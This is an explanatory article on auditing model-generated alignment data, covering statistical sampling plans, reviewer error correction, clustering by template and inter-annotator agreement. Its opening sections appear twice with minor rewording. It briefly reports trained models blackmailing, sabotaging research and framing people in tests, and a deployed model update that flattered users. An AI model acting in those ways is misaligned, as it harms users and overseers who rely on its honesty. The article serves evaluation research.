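# Human review of generated alignment data: sampling, agreement, expertise, fatigue and missed flaws

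## Generated alignment data and what a human audit of it checks

Generated alignment data consists of examples that a language model writes and developers use to train or test another model's values and conduct. Alignment here means how well a model's behaviour matches what its developers intend. Developers usually put their intentions into a document first. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) sets out the values and behaviour that Anthropic wants from its Claude models, and OpenAI has a comparable document, the Model Spec. A language model can turn such a document into thousands of concrete cases. In an audit, people read and judge a sample of these cases to assess the quality of the whole dataset. A reviewer is anyone who does this, whether a crowdworker, a trained annotator or an expert.

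### The three common forms

One invented example can illustrate all three. A user wants to open a shop for hand-painted phone cases in a town of 4,000 people and asks a model for its honest opinion. The rent is $3,000 a month and each case earns $6 in profit. The plan is weak because covering the rent alone would take 500 sales a month, one for every eight inhabitants. The value in question is honest feedback.

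The simplest form pairs a prompt with an example answer that the model in training learns to imitate. Here the answer might be, "The rent alone takes 500 sales a month in a town of 4,000, so I would not sign the lease." In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) describe an Anthropic dataset of this form called "difficult advice", in which the model advises a user facing an ethical dilemma. Claude drafted the user's message from a section of the constitution, improved the draft, wrote a first answer, and then rewrote that answer using the relevant section. The final rewrite mattered most. When the team left it out, the trained model misbehaved in 19% of test scenarios (blackmail, sabotage of research, framing someone for a crime), which they report as nineteen times the rate with the rewrite.

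A pair of answers adds a bad example to the good one. The developer marks one answer as chosen and the other as rejected, and training pushes the model towards the chosen one. For the phone-case shop, the rejected answer might be: "What a lovely idea, and with your passion the customers are bound to come." Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Specalign*, generate such pairs from the Model Spec. One model writes requests meant to make another break a rule. An automated judge, a language model prompted to grade or label examples, then checks the reply. If it finds a breach, the reply becomes the rejected answer, and the model to be trained on the data is given the rules and writes the chosen one. No person has looked at the labels up to that point.

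The remaining form is a test item, which pairs a prompt with an expected answer, often written as a short marking rule, or rubric. For the shop, the rubric could be "A good answer states that likely sales do not cover the rent; encouragement alone fails." *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) presents 596 such prompts from OpenAI, which test 225 separate points of the Model Spec. In one, the developer has told the model to always reply with a single haiku, the user asks for three, and any answer other than a single haiku fails. Researchers outside the companies build similar sets. For *SpecEval* (2025), they had a model write test prompts for each statement in the developers' published specifications. Even a few errors in test items are worrying because a bad rubric misgrades every model that takes the test, while one bad answer among ten thousand training examples probably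 does little harm.

Developers also train on generated articles and stories about how an AI behaves. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) describes the usual method, in which developers split one specification into separate target values and generate many varied documents that each reinforce a few of those values. These documents need not contain a user or an answer, so the points below about advice apply to them only loosely.

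### Why developers generate the data, and where people still read it

One reason to generate alignment data is that human data is expensive. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, an online textbook, says getting the most out of human data costs hundreds of thousands of dollars, or millions, and requires writing very detailed instructions and managing outside annotation firms. Wang and colleagues spent under four cents in model fees on each successful exchange, which yields one pair, though this figure excludes the cost of engineers and any human checking. They also say that a specification changes often and that turning each new version into examples by hand is slow. *A Survey on Evaluating Quality and Trustworthiness in LLM-Generated Data* gives coverage as another reason.

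 signal

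## Generated alignment data and what a human audit of it checks

Generated alignment data consists of examples that a language model writes and that developers use to train or test another model's values and conduct. Alignment means the fit between what a model does and what its developers intend. Developers usually write down their intentions first. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) sets out the values and behaviour that Anthropic wants from its Claude models, and OpenAI has a comparable document, the Model Spec. A language model can turn such a document into thousands of concrete cases. In an audit, people read a sample of these cases to judge the quality of the whole dataset. A reviewer is anyone who does this, whether a crowdworker, a trained annotator or an expert.

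### The three common forms

One invented example about the value of honest feedback can illustrate all three. A user wants to open a shop for hand-painted phone cases in a town of 4,000 people and asks a model for its honest opinion. The rent is $3,000 a month, and each case brings a profit of $6. The plan is weak because covering the rent alone would take 500 sales a month, one for every eight inhabitants.

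In its simplest form, generated alignment data pairs a prompt with an answer that the model in training learns to imitate, such as "The rent alone takes 500 sales a month in a town of 4,000, so I would not sign the lease." *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes a dataset of this form at Anthropic called "difficult advice", in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the model advises. Claude drafted the user's message from a section of the constitution, improved the draft, wrote a first answer, and then rewrote that answer with the relevant section in view. The final rewrite mattered most, since without it the trained model misbehaved in 19% of test scenarios (blackmail, sabotage of research, framing someone for a crime), which the paper reports as a nineteenfold difference.

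In a pair of answers, the developer marks the good one as chosen and the bad one as rejected, and training pushes the model towards the chosen one. For the phone-case shop, the rejected answer might be, "What a lovely idea, and with your passion the customers are bound to come." *Specalign* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) generates such pairs from the Model Spec. One model writes requests designed to make another model break a rule. An automated judge, which is a language model prompted to grade or label examples, then checks the reply. If the judge finds a breach, the reply becomes the rejected answer, and the model that will later be trained on the data is given the rules and writes the chosen one. No person checks the labels during this procedure.

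The remaining form is a test item, which is a prompt with an expected answer, often written as a short marking rule, or rubric. For the shop, the rubric could be: "A good answer states that likely sales do not cover the rent; encouragement alone fails." *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) presents 596 such prompts from OpenAI, which test 225 separate points of the Model Spec. In one of them, the developer has told the model to reply only with a single haiku, the user asks for three, and any answer but a single haiku fails. Researchers outside the companies build similar sets. *SpecEval* (2025) used a model to write test prompts for each statement in the developers' published specifications. Even a few errors in test items are worrying because a bad rubric can misgrade every model that takes the test, whereas one bad answer among ten thousand training examples probably does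 little harm.

Developers also train models on generated articles and stories about how an AI behaves. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) describes the usual method, which is to split one specification into separate target values and generate many varied documents that each reinforce a few of them. These documents don't have to contain a user or an answer, so the points below about advice apply to them only loosely.

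### Why developers generate the data, and where people still read it

One reason to generate alignment data is money. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, an online textbook, puts the cost of getting the most out of human data at hundreds of thousands to millions of dollars, and the work also requires very detailed instructions and managing outside annotation firms. Wang and colleagues spent under four cents in model fees on each successful exchange, which yields one pair, though that figure excludes the cost of engineers and any human checking. They also cite speed, because specifications change often and turning each new version into examples by hand is slow. *A Survey on Evaluating Quality and Trustworthiness in LLM-Generated Data* (2026) adds coverage as a reason, since generated text extends a dataset to more skills, formats and domains, while people supply the starting examples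 and do spot checks.

How much of the generated data people read varies a great deal, and OpenAI's test items got close attention. OpenAI says it produced an earlier set through model generation and expert human review. Guo and Wolfe report that, for the 2026 set, at least one researcher checked that each prompt was realistic and meaningfully tested its point. Researchers also checked each rubric. The team then wrote sample answers, people labelled them compliant or not, and an automated judge graded the same answers with the rubric. Where the two verdicts differed, someone looked again for a fault in the rubric, the judge's interpretation of it or the human label. OpenAI seems right not to have assumed that the human label was correct.

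Kutasov and colleagues generated over 300 million tokens of documents about the constitution (a token is a word or a piece of one), which is too much for anyone to read in full. For their dialogues, they relied on automated judges and on rewriting by Claude. The main evidence of human reading is a set of notes to the model that wrote the prompts. The notes' writer, who had evidently read many transcripts, pointed out that too many system prompts began with "You are", too many users introduced themselves by name, and the users' messages were longer and tidier than what people really type.

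People also read transcripts to check the judge. In *Bloom*, Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (2025) describe an Anthropic tool that generates test scenarios for any behaviour a researcher names, such as "delusional sycophancy". They corrected the judge's instructions after reading transcripts, then scored 40 transcripts by hand and compared their scores with the judges'. The best judge's scores followed the human ones closely, with a rank correlation of 0.86. But the 40 transcripts covered 12 behaviours, and three or four transcripts per behaviour are very little evidence of how well the judge recognises any one of them.

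In *ValuePilot* (2025), a research project on decisions that involve values, four reviewers with backgrounds in AI and psychology went to the other extreme and read every generated example. Few developers could do the same with a large training set, so most have to review a sample, and the size of that sample matters.

### What an audit can ask

"Is this example good?" is too loose an instruction for a reviewer, because it runs together questions that can have different answers.

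A human audit checks, among other things, whether the labels are right. A label is what the dataset asserts about an example, such as that an answer is the better of two, breaks a rule or passes. In *PADMÉ* (2026), a project that generates preference labels for testing automated judges, the labels matched the majority of three human annotators in 73.3% of pairs before filtering and 84.6% after, though the majority may not always have been right. Wang and colleagues had two doctoral students and a language model check whether each chosen answer obeyed the specification and each rejected one violated it. They report how often these raters agreed with one another, which is not quite the same as how many labels the raters upheld.

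An answer can have the right label and still not express the intended value. "I am not able to assess business plans" contains no flattery, so the label "not sycophantic" is correct, but the user with the phone cases gets no honest feedback. Results from Kutasov and colleagues suggest that this difference matters in training. They trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts in which, according to an automated judge, the assistant always declined to do the wrong thing. Misconduct in the tests fell only from 22% to 15%. Training on answers in which the assistant also reasoned openly about ethics and values reduced it to about 3%. A reviewer who checked only for the right action would have passed both sets.

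Whether the answer is good in substance is a separate question. A model might tell the user that phone cases are going out of fashion and mugs would sell better, which is candid but ignores the rent, and a reviewer would have to do the sum to notice. Harder cases need knowledge that most reviewers lack. Kutasov and colleagues print one transcript, chosen at random, in which a security architect for a power grid asks whether the share of network capacity that automated defences can affect without human approval should stay at 10% or rise to 20 or 25%. The answer gives no number, on the ground that the model does not know the grid. It suggests tiers based on how reversible a measure is, and asks what caused an outage in 2019. It expresses clearly enough the value that people should make consequential decisions, but a layperson can hardly tell whether it is good advice for a grid engineer, or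 whether omitting the number is prudent or evasive.

Finally, an audit may check whether the set is varied enough. Thousands of dialogues about phone-case shops would teach a model very little about honesty in general, even if each one were sound. The reviewers' criteria in *ValuePilot* included diversity of scenarios, realism, coherence and value alignment. At Anthropic, Kutasov and colleagues barred the generating model from using certain common names, including Chen, Sarah and Emily, to avoid repetition. A reviewer who judges dialogues one at a time has no reason to flag a common name, because the repetition is visible only across dialogues.

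### Sycophancy, vagueness and empty hedging

These three flaws can all sit in a fluent, polite answer, which is what makes them awkward to audit.

Sycophancy is agreement with, or praise of, the user beyond what the facts or the merits warrant. An example is "You have clearly thought this through better than most founders, and your instinct about the location is spot on." *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) similarly defines it as validating the user's stated opinions when the model should be neutral and objective. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) broadens the term to include validating a user's doubts, fuelling anger and urging impulsive actions. Under any of these definitions, praise is not in itself a flaw, so the reviewer must first decide whether the founder's plan deserves it.

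Vagueness means making broad statements on many points with no specific claim that anyone could check or use. An example is "Success will depend on your marketing, your costs, your location and how well you know your customers," which is true but would be equally true of many other businesses. Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that annotators let vagueness pass because they have less reason to penalise a statement that is hard to prove false.

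Empty hedging means adding qualifications or appeals to balance that convey no real uncertainty and leave the question unanswered, such as "There are good arguments on both sides, and only you can decide what matters most to you." Other hedges are useful because the user learns what is unknown and what would change the answer, as in "I don't know how many tourists come through in summer; without several hundred buyers a month from outside, the shop loses money." A reviewer who flags every qualification will flag the useful ones as well.

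### Preferring an answer and finding a flaw

In a preference judgement, a reviewer chooses the better of two answers. In flaw detection, the reviewer decides whether an answer has a named flaw. Using preference judgements in place of flaw detection is a mistake.

Bharadwaj and colleagues had a model rewrite answers to increase a feature such as sycophancy or vagueness while keeping the rest as constant as possible. For each feature, three people judged 100 pairs of answers, and the majority decided which answer in each pair was better. Such a vote measures how much people like or mind the feature. It doesn't show whether someone who picked a flattering answer missed the flattery or noticed it but found the frank answer too curt. It also doesn't reveal a flaw that both answers share.

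OpenAI ran into this difficulty with a whole model in April 2025, when an update made GPT-4o noticeably more sycophantic. In a trial before launch, the small number of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but according to OpenAI, they never explicitly flagged sycophancy in hands-on testing, and the company had no specific test for it before deployment. OpenAI launched the update based on the users' reactions and began to withdraw it three days later. Nobody had asked the experts directly about flattery, so it is impossible to know whether they would have caught the flaw if asked.

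Some designs fall in between. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) attaches explicit rubrics to contested prompts, so that researchers can inspect which answer a crowd preferred and why.

Sensitivity and the false-alarm rate together measure how well a reviewer detects a flaw. Sensitivity is the share of flawed examples that the reviewer flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of sound examples that the reviewer flags. Both are necessary because a reviewer who flags everything has perfect sensitivity but does not separate flawed examples from sound ones. Calculating either rate requires knowing which examples are actually flawed, and a preference vote does not establish that.

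In an invented batch of 20,000 generated dialogues, a user asks for frank advice (on a business plan, a manuscript, a job offer) and a model answers. 1,000 of the answers (5%) are sycophantic. One reviewer reads the whole batch, which takes 1,000 hours at three minutes a dialogue, with a sensitivity of 60% and a false-alarm rate of 5%. The reviewer flags 600 of the sycophantic answers and 950 of the 19,000 sound ones. Estimating the flaw rate from those 1,550 flags would give 7.75% instead of 5%, and 400 sycophantic answers would still go into training.

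## How many examples must be read

Reading all 20,000 dialogues in the invented batch would take 1,000 hours, so a developer will usually read a few hundred and generalise from those. Many choose the number by feel. In the interview study *Examining the Expanding Role of Synthetic Data Throughout the AI Development Pipeline* (2025), practitioners mostly validated generated data by manual inspection, which they called "spot-checking" or "eyeballing". Calculating the sample size is a better method, and the arithmetic is simple if the sample is random and the reviewer makes no mistakes. Neither assumption is safe, and a reviewer's mistakes can distort the results more than a small sample does.

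### A sample with no flaws

A batch may contain sycophantic answers even if a reviewer spends ten hours reading 200 random dialogues and finds none. If the flaw rate is p, the probability that all 200 are sound is (1 − p)^200. At a flaw rate of 1%, this is 13%, so a batch of 20,000 dialogues with 200 sycophantic answers would fairly often yield a clean sample.

When a sample contains no flaws, the usual upper bound on the flaw rate is the rate at which there would be only a 5% chance of drawing such a sample. For a sample of 200 dialogues, solving (1 − p)^200 = 0.05 gives p = 1.49%, or about 300 dialogues out of 20,000. This is a 95% bound because an auditor who always calculates it this way will set it too low in at most 5% of audits. The rule of three approximates the bound by dividing 3 by the number of examples read.

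The same equation gives the sample size for a planned audit. For a sample to have a 95% chance of including at least one case of a flaw that affects 1% of examples, 0.99^n must fall to 0.05, which takes 299 examples, or 15 hours of reading. Kaur (2026) gets the same figure in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* for safety tests in which a model produces no harmful answer. For a flaw that affects 0.1% of examples, the number rises to 2,995. Random reading is therefore a poor way to look for rare but serious flaws, such as one answer in a thousand that praises a user's plan to stop taking insulin.

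These formulas treat the draws as independent, as if the reviewer put each dialogue back before taking the next. In practice, reviewers don't read the same dialogue twice, so the exact chances come from the hypergeometric distribution, which describes draws without replacement. For 200 flawed dialogues among 20,000, it lowers the requirement only from 299 to 296. A batch of 1,000 with 10 flawed requires 258 examples, and a dataset of two million with the same flaw rate requires 299. Reading a fixed percentage makes little sense, since 5% would mean 50 examples from the small batch and 100,000 from the large dataset.

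### Estimating the flaw rate

If the reviewer finds 10 sycophantic answers among the 200, the best estimate of the flaw rate is 5%, but other rates could easily have produced the same count. *On Efficient and Statistical Quality Estimation for Data Annotation* (Klie, Haladjian and colleagues, 2024) recommends reporting an exact confidence interval. Its lower end is the flaw rate at which 2.5% of samples would contain 10 or more flaws, and its upper end is the rate at which 2.5% would contain 10 or fewer. Here the interval runs from 2.4% to 9.0%, or about 480 to 1,800 sycophantic answers in the batch. With 25 flaws in 500 examples, it narrows to between 3.3% and 7.3%.

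The textbook formula for a confidence interval, which adds and subtracts a multiple of the standard error, performs badly near 0% and 100%. With no flaws in 200 examples, it gives an interval from 0% to 0%, which would mean the batch is certainly perfect.

*Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild* (Klie et al., 2023) surveyed 591 publications that introduced text datasets. It found 80 published error rates, 64 of them based on a subset of the data. The median subset was 200 examples. No publication gave a statistical reason for its subset size, and most used a round number or a percentage. The survey recommends checking at least 500 examples, or the whole dataset if it is smaller, because about 456 examples give a margin of error of plus or minus two percentage points when the true error rate is 5%.

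Some projects still use small samples. *Agent-R$^2$* (2026), which generates productivity tasks for training AI agents, reports an audit of 100 examples, 14 of which had questions that only partly matched the intended workflow. The exact interval for 14 in 100 is about 8% to 22%. That is enough to show that the problem is common, but a developer who changed the generating prompt and then found 9 such examples in another 100 could not tell whether the change had helped.

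### Accepting or rejecting a batch

Often the developer only has to decide whether to train on the batch or generate it again. Acceptance sampling is a direct way to make that decision. Klie and colleagues borrow it from manufacturing, where a buyer inspects some items from a delivery and returns the whole delivery if too many of them are defective.

The developer must first choose two flaw rates, one acceptable and one unacceptable, and the highest tolerable risk of a wrong decision at each. In the example of the 20,000 dialogues, a flaw rate of 1% is acceptable and 5% is unacceptable. The risk of rejecting a batch with a 1% flaw rate may be at most 5%, and the risk of accepting a batch with a 5% flaw rate at most 10%. A single sampling plan then consists of a sample size and the maximum number of flaws allowed in the sample. The developer can find both by trying maximums from zero upwards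 until a sample size meets both risk limits.

| Flaws allowed | Fewest examples that keep the risk of accepting a 5% batch to 10% | Most examples that keep the risk of rejecting a 1% batch to 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45 | 5 |
| 1 | 77 | 35 |
| 2 | 105 | 82 |
| 3 | 132 | 137 |

If no flaws are allowed, the reviewer must read at least 45 examples to stop a bad batch, but reading more than five would make a good batch fail too often. Both requirements can be met only if at least three flaws are allowed. The reviewer then reads 132 dialogues, which takes under seven hours, and the developer rejects the batch if more than three are sycophantic.

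When between 1% and 5% of a batch is flawed, whether it passes depends partly on chance. Under this plan, a batch with 2% flawed examples passes 73% of the time, and one with 3% passes 44% of the time. *Chapter 2 Attribute Sampling Plans*, part of an online text on quality control, plots these probabilities as an operating characteristic curve. The curve gets steeper as the sample grows, but only full inspection separates all good batches from all bad ones.

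The 10% risk is also easy to misread. It is the chance that a batch with a 5% error rate passes, which may be quite different from the chance that a batch that passed is bad. If nearly all of a generator's batches are bad, most of the accepted ones will be bad too. Klie and colleagues word this loosely at one point.

A double sampling plan starts with a smaller sample. If it contains very few flaws, the developer accepts the batch, and if it contains many, the developer rejects it. If the number falls in between, the reviewer reads a second sample and the developer decides using the combined count. The reviewer can stop partway through the second sample once the count passes the limit, a practice called curtailment.

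A sequential plan extends this by making a decision after every example. It compares how likely the results so far would be at a 5% flaw rate with how likely they would be at 1%, and stops when the ratio is high or low enough. With the same four numbers, a standard sequential test accepts the batch after 55 dialogues with no flaws, or after 95 with one flaw. It rejects the batch if two of the first nine dialogues are flawed, or three of the first 49. If the true rate is between 1% and 5%, the test can run long, so Klie and colleagues recommend stopping at the single plan's sample size (132 here) and applying that plan's limit.

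How much reading this saves depends on the case. Klie and colleagues tried the methods on two datasets whose label errors other researchers had already counted. CoNLL 2003, which marks names in text, has errors in 6.42% of its sentences, and IMDB, which labels texts by sentiment, has errors in 2.01%. Their strict setting accepts at 1% and rejects at 3%, and their relaxed setting accepts at 2% and rejects at 5%. For comparison, they calculated how many examples an interval would need for a margin of one percentage point (strict) or two (relaxed). That number depends on the error rate the planner expects, so each row has two figures for the interval.

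| Dataset and setting | Single | Double, curtailed | Sequential, curtailed | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoNLL 2003, strict | 585 | 361 | 92 | 803 or 1,389 |
| CoNLL 2003, relaxed | 278 | 185 | 98 | 288 or 443 |
| IMDB, strict | 682 | 683 | 462 | 992 or 1,993 |
| IMDB, relaxed | 305 | 348 | 155 | 260 or 501 |

The paper claims a saving of up to 50%. A sequential plan can save far more than that on a clearly bad dataset, as the first row shows. But on IMDB with the relaxed setting, the single plan needs 305 examples while the interval may need only 260, so the single plan may save nothing. Only the sequential plan, which needs 155 on average, is sure to need less reading there.

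Interval estimation and acceptance sampling also offer different guarantees. An interval shows roughly how common flaws are, while an acceptance sampling plan only determines whether to accept or reject the batch. After 55 clean dialogues the sequential test accepts the batch, yet the 95% upper bound on its flaw rate is still 5.3%. Acceptance sampling suits generated data well when the developer can cheaply discard a batch and generate another. To find out whether a new prompt has lowered the flaw rate from 4% to 2%, the developer needs an estimate.

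### Reviewers who miss flaws

A larger sample cannot fix flaws in how reviewers judge each example. A likely case is TACRED, a dataset that labels relations between people, organisations and the like. According to the 2023 survey, its creators inspected 300 instances and estimated an error rate of 6.7%, but other researchers later inspected every instance and found 23.9%. Sample size explains very little of this gap, although the survey cites it as an argument for large enough samples. At the higher rate, a random 300 instances would contain about 72 errors, and the chance of drawing only the 20 that were reported is negligible. Unless the sample was far from random, the first inspectors either missed most of the errors or applied a laxer standard. Had they read 3,000 instances in the same way, they would probably have reported a similar figure with a narrower interval.

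The plan with 132 dialogues is just as vulnerable. If a reviewer catches 50% of flaws and never raises a false alarm, a batch with 5% flawed dialogues looks like one with 2.5% and passes 58% of the time instead of 10%. False alarms make a batch look more flawed and pass less often. This effect is drastic for the reviewer from the earlier example, who catches 60% of flaws and wrongly flags 5% of sound answers.

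| True flaw rate | Passes with a perfect reviewer | Passes with 50% sensitivity, no false alarms | Passes with 60% sensitivity, 5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 100% | 10% |
| 1% | 96% | over 99% | 6% |
| 2% | 73% | 96% | 4% |
| 3% | 44% | 86% | 2% |
| 5% | 10% | 58% | 1% |

The test in the last column is useless because even a flawless batch fails it nine times out of ten. A developer using it might relax the limit until batches start to pass, without knowing what they contain.

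Industrial statisticians have long dealt with this problem. *Effects of False and Incomplete Identification of Defective Items* gives tables for two-stage plans with imperfect inspectors, and *Signal detection for human error correction in quality control* proposes using the known error rates to design plans that compensate for them. In the simple case where reviewers catch 50% of flaws and raise no false alarms, the developer can keep the limit of three flaws and raise the sample from 132 to 266, but only if that detection rate is known.

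The same knowledge allows a correction to an estimated flaw rate. A reviewer's flags come from flawed examples that the reviewer catches and sound examples that the reviewer wrongly flags, so

observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + false-alarm rate × (1 − true rate).

Solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (observed rate − false-alarm rate) / (sensitivity − false-alarm rate).

Epidemiologists call this the Rogan–Gladen estimator, after a 1978 paper, and *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) gives it in this form for automated judges. In the invented batch, the reviewer flagged 7.75% of the dialogues. Subtracting the 5% false-alarm rate leaves 2.75%. Dividing that by 55%, which is the 60% detection rate minus the 5% false-alarm rate, gives the true rate of 5%.

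Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, point out that the formula fails when sensitivity equals the false-alarm rate, because the denominator is then zero. For example, a reviewer who cannot recognise mild flattery might flag 20% of the sycophantic answers and 20% of the sound ones. After reading all 20,000 dialogues, this reviewer would have flagged about 4,000, whether the batch contained a thousand sycophantic answers or none. A larger sample would not help, because the flags do not depend on whether an answer is sycophantic.

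The correction loses precision well before the two rates are equal. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that it becomes unstable and the interval can widen sharply when the denominator is small. Even for the reviewer with rates of 60% and 5%, 200 verdicts after correction estimate the flaw rate only about as precisely as 40 verdicts from a perfect reviewer, even if both rates are known exactly.

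Edwards and colleagues describe a survey in which 12 of 225 pregnant women tested positive for HIV on a rapid test, a rate of 5.3%. Correcting for the test's errors lowers this to 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from zero to well above 5.3%. Most of that uncertainty comes from the false-alarm rate, which the researchers had to estimate from one false positive among 32 uninfected people. An audit for an uncommon flaw has the same weakness, because when nearly all examples are sound, a small error in the estimated false-alarm rate can be larger than the flaw rate itself.

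Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, calculate how many trusted labels it takes to measure a judge's errors. In one of their cases, the judge correctly identifies 90% of correct answers and 70% of incorrect ones, and passes 30% of all answers. Even if the judge grades an unlimited number of answers, a confidence interval narrower than ten percentage points requires about 200 trusted labels. They suggest starting with ten correct and ten incorrect answers, then collecting more of whichever kind contributes most to the uncertainty. Their method treats human verdicts as correct. An audit of human reviewers cannot assume this, so it needs flaws known in some other way, such as ones planted deliberately.

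Sampling error can also push the corrected figure below zero. If the reviewer with a false-alarm rate of 5% flags only 4% of a sample, the formula gives a true rate of −1.8%. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), in which a model classified pairs of review comments as similar or not, sets such results to zero. Its correction also assumes the model's error rates are the same across all 65,704 pairs. That assumption is doubtful for value-laden dialogues, because a reviewer who catches obvious flattery may well miss a compliment in an otherwise critical answer. A sensitivity measured on obvious flattery would then make the corrected flaw rate too low.

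When reviewers' sensitivity is unknown, a clean sample is weak evidence that flaws are rare. If reviewers catch every flaw, 200 clean dialogues put the upper bound on the flaw rate at 1.5%. If they catch half, the bound is 3%, and if they catch a fifth, it is 7.4%. *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of an automated judge that caught roughly a fifth of known failure patterns, concludes that readers can infer little about the true rate from a reported rate near zero.

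### Different kinds of request and shared templates

A plain random sample can contain very few examples from a small group. Suppose 12,000 of the dialogues concern business plans, 6,000 concern manuscripts and 2,000 concern job offers, with flaw rates of 2%, 6% and 20%, so that there are still 1,000 sycophantic answers in total. A random sample of 200 will include about 20 job offers, and even if all 20 were clean, the upper bound on the flaw rate for job offers would be 14%.

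In stratified sampling, the auditor divides the dataset into groups (strata) and draws a random sample from each. With about 67 dialogues per group, finding no flaws in the job offers would give an upper bound of 4.4% on their flaw rate. To estimate the overall flaw rate, the auditor must weight each group's rate by its share of the dataset: 0.6 × 2% + 0.3 × 6% + 0.1 × 20% = 5%. The plain average of the three rates, 9.3%, would be much too high because job offers make up a third of the sample but only a tenth of the batch.

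In this example, stratification mainly keeps any group from going almost unread, and it does not make the overall estimate much more precise. *When2Call* (2025), which presents a dataset on when a model should call an external tool, reports checking 50 generated samples of each type at every prompt revision. This is a sensible way to find recurring faults, though 50 clean samples of a type still leave an upper bound of 5.8% on its flaw rate.

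Templates are another difficulty, because a generating model may repeatedly fill in the same outline, such as "I want to open a [shop] in a town of [number] people. Be honest, is it a good idea?" If an outline tends to make the model flatter the user, many of the dialogues built from it will have that flaw, and a reviewer who has read nine of them will learn little from a tenth.

The design effect measures this loss. It is the actual variance of an estimate divided by the variance that a simple random sample of the same size would have (*Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*, 2026). If reviewers read the same number of examples from each template, the design effect is approximately 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is that number and ρ (rho) is the correlation within templates. The correlation is 0 if dialogues from the same template are no more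 alike than dialogues from different templates, and 1 if each template's dialogues are either all flawed or all sound.

Suppose the 20,000 dialogues come from 2,000 templates with ten dialogues each, and an auditor picks 20 templates and reads all ten dialogues from each. If the correlation between dialogues from the same template is 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.3 = 3.7. The 200 dialogues then give about as much information as 200 / 3.7 = 54 independent ones, and the confidence interval is nearly twice as wide as it would be for 200 independent dialogues.

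A correlation of 0.3 is plausible. *Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of which people language models name in their answers, measured a correlation of 0.258 among answers to the same prompt. With an average of 20 answers per prompt, the design effect was 5.90, so 2,400 answers carried as much information as 407 independent ones. By contrast, *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) found almost no loss of information in data from Arena, a platform where people compare models' answers, because users rarely repeat a prompt.

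If the auditor draws 200 dialogues at random from the whole file of 20,000, the ordinary formulas describe the batch correctly, even though about nine pairs will happen to share a template. Reading one dialogue from each of 200 random templates works equally well. The sample is less informative if the auditor reads the first 200 lines of a file sorted by template, or picks a few templates and reads them thoroughly. If the generator had used only 20 templates for the entire batch, ten dialogues from each would make a good stratified sample of that batch, but they would be much weaker evidence about the next batch if it came from new templates.

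Kaur advises against putting the effective sample size of 54 into the formula for a clean sample, because the exact interval needs a real count of independent trials. The formula would give an upper bound of 5.4%. She instead recommends a beta-binomial model, in which the flaw rate varies from template to template. For 20 templates with ten clean dialogues each and a correlation of 0.3, that model gives a bound of about 3.4%, more than twice the 1.5% for independent examples. If the correlation were 1, the reviewer would in effect have read only 20 examples, and the bound would be 14%.

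When reviewers find some flaws, *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) offers clustered standard errors, which use the similarity observed within each group instead of an assumed correlation. Another method is to resample whole groups, as *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* does with 82 scientific papers. Each of its 10,000 rounds draws 82 papers with replacement, varies the judge's estimated error rates, and reapplies the Rogan–Gladen correction. An auditor could do the same with templates and reviewers, and the resulting interval would reflect both the repetition in the data and the uncertainty about what the reviewers miss.

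## What published audits report, and what agreement between reviewers means

Published audits seldom measure how many flaws their reviewers miss, although a developer needs to know this to correct an audit for missed flaws. If they report anything about reviewers' reliability, they usually report inter-annotator agreement, which is how often reviewers who independently judge the same examples give the same verdict. Agreement is much easier to measure because nobody needs to know which examples are actually flawed, but for the same reason it can't show whether the reviewers are right.

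### Raw agreement, kappa and alpha

Suppose two reviewers read the same 200 dialogues and decide whether each answer is sycophantic. They pass the same 180 and flag the same 4. Of the other 16, each reviewer flags 8 that the other passes.

| | Reviewer B passes | Reviewer B flags |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer A passes | 180 | 8 |
| Reviewer A flags | 8 | 4 |

Raw agreement is the share of examples on which the reviewers' verdicts match, here 184 out of 200, or 92%. Most of that agreement could have arisen by chance, because each reviewer flags only 12 dialogues, or 6%. If they had each chosen those 12 at random, they would still have agreed on 88.72% of the dialogues on average, with both passing 88.36% (0.94 × 0.94) and both flagging 0.36% (0.06 × 0.06).

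Cohen's kappa subtracts this chance agreement. James (2026), in *Counting on Consensus*, a guide to agreement measures, gives the formula as

κ = (P_o − P_e) / (1 − P_e),

where P_o is the observed agreement and P_e is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each reviewer uses each verdict. Here κ = (0.92 − 0.8872) / (1 − 0.8872) = 0.29. The reviewers have covered 29% of the distance between chance and perfect agreement. A kappa of 0 means they did no better than chance, and a negative value means they did worse.

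Krippendorff's alpha is calculated from disagreement as α = 1 − D_o / D_e, where D_o is the observed disagreement (8% here) and D_e is the disagreement expected by chance. The two reviewers gave 400 verdicts, 24 of them flags. Pairing all 400 at random would produce mismatches in 11.3% of pairs, so alpha is 1 − 0.08 / 0.113 = 0.29.

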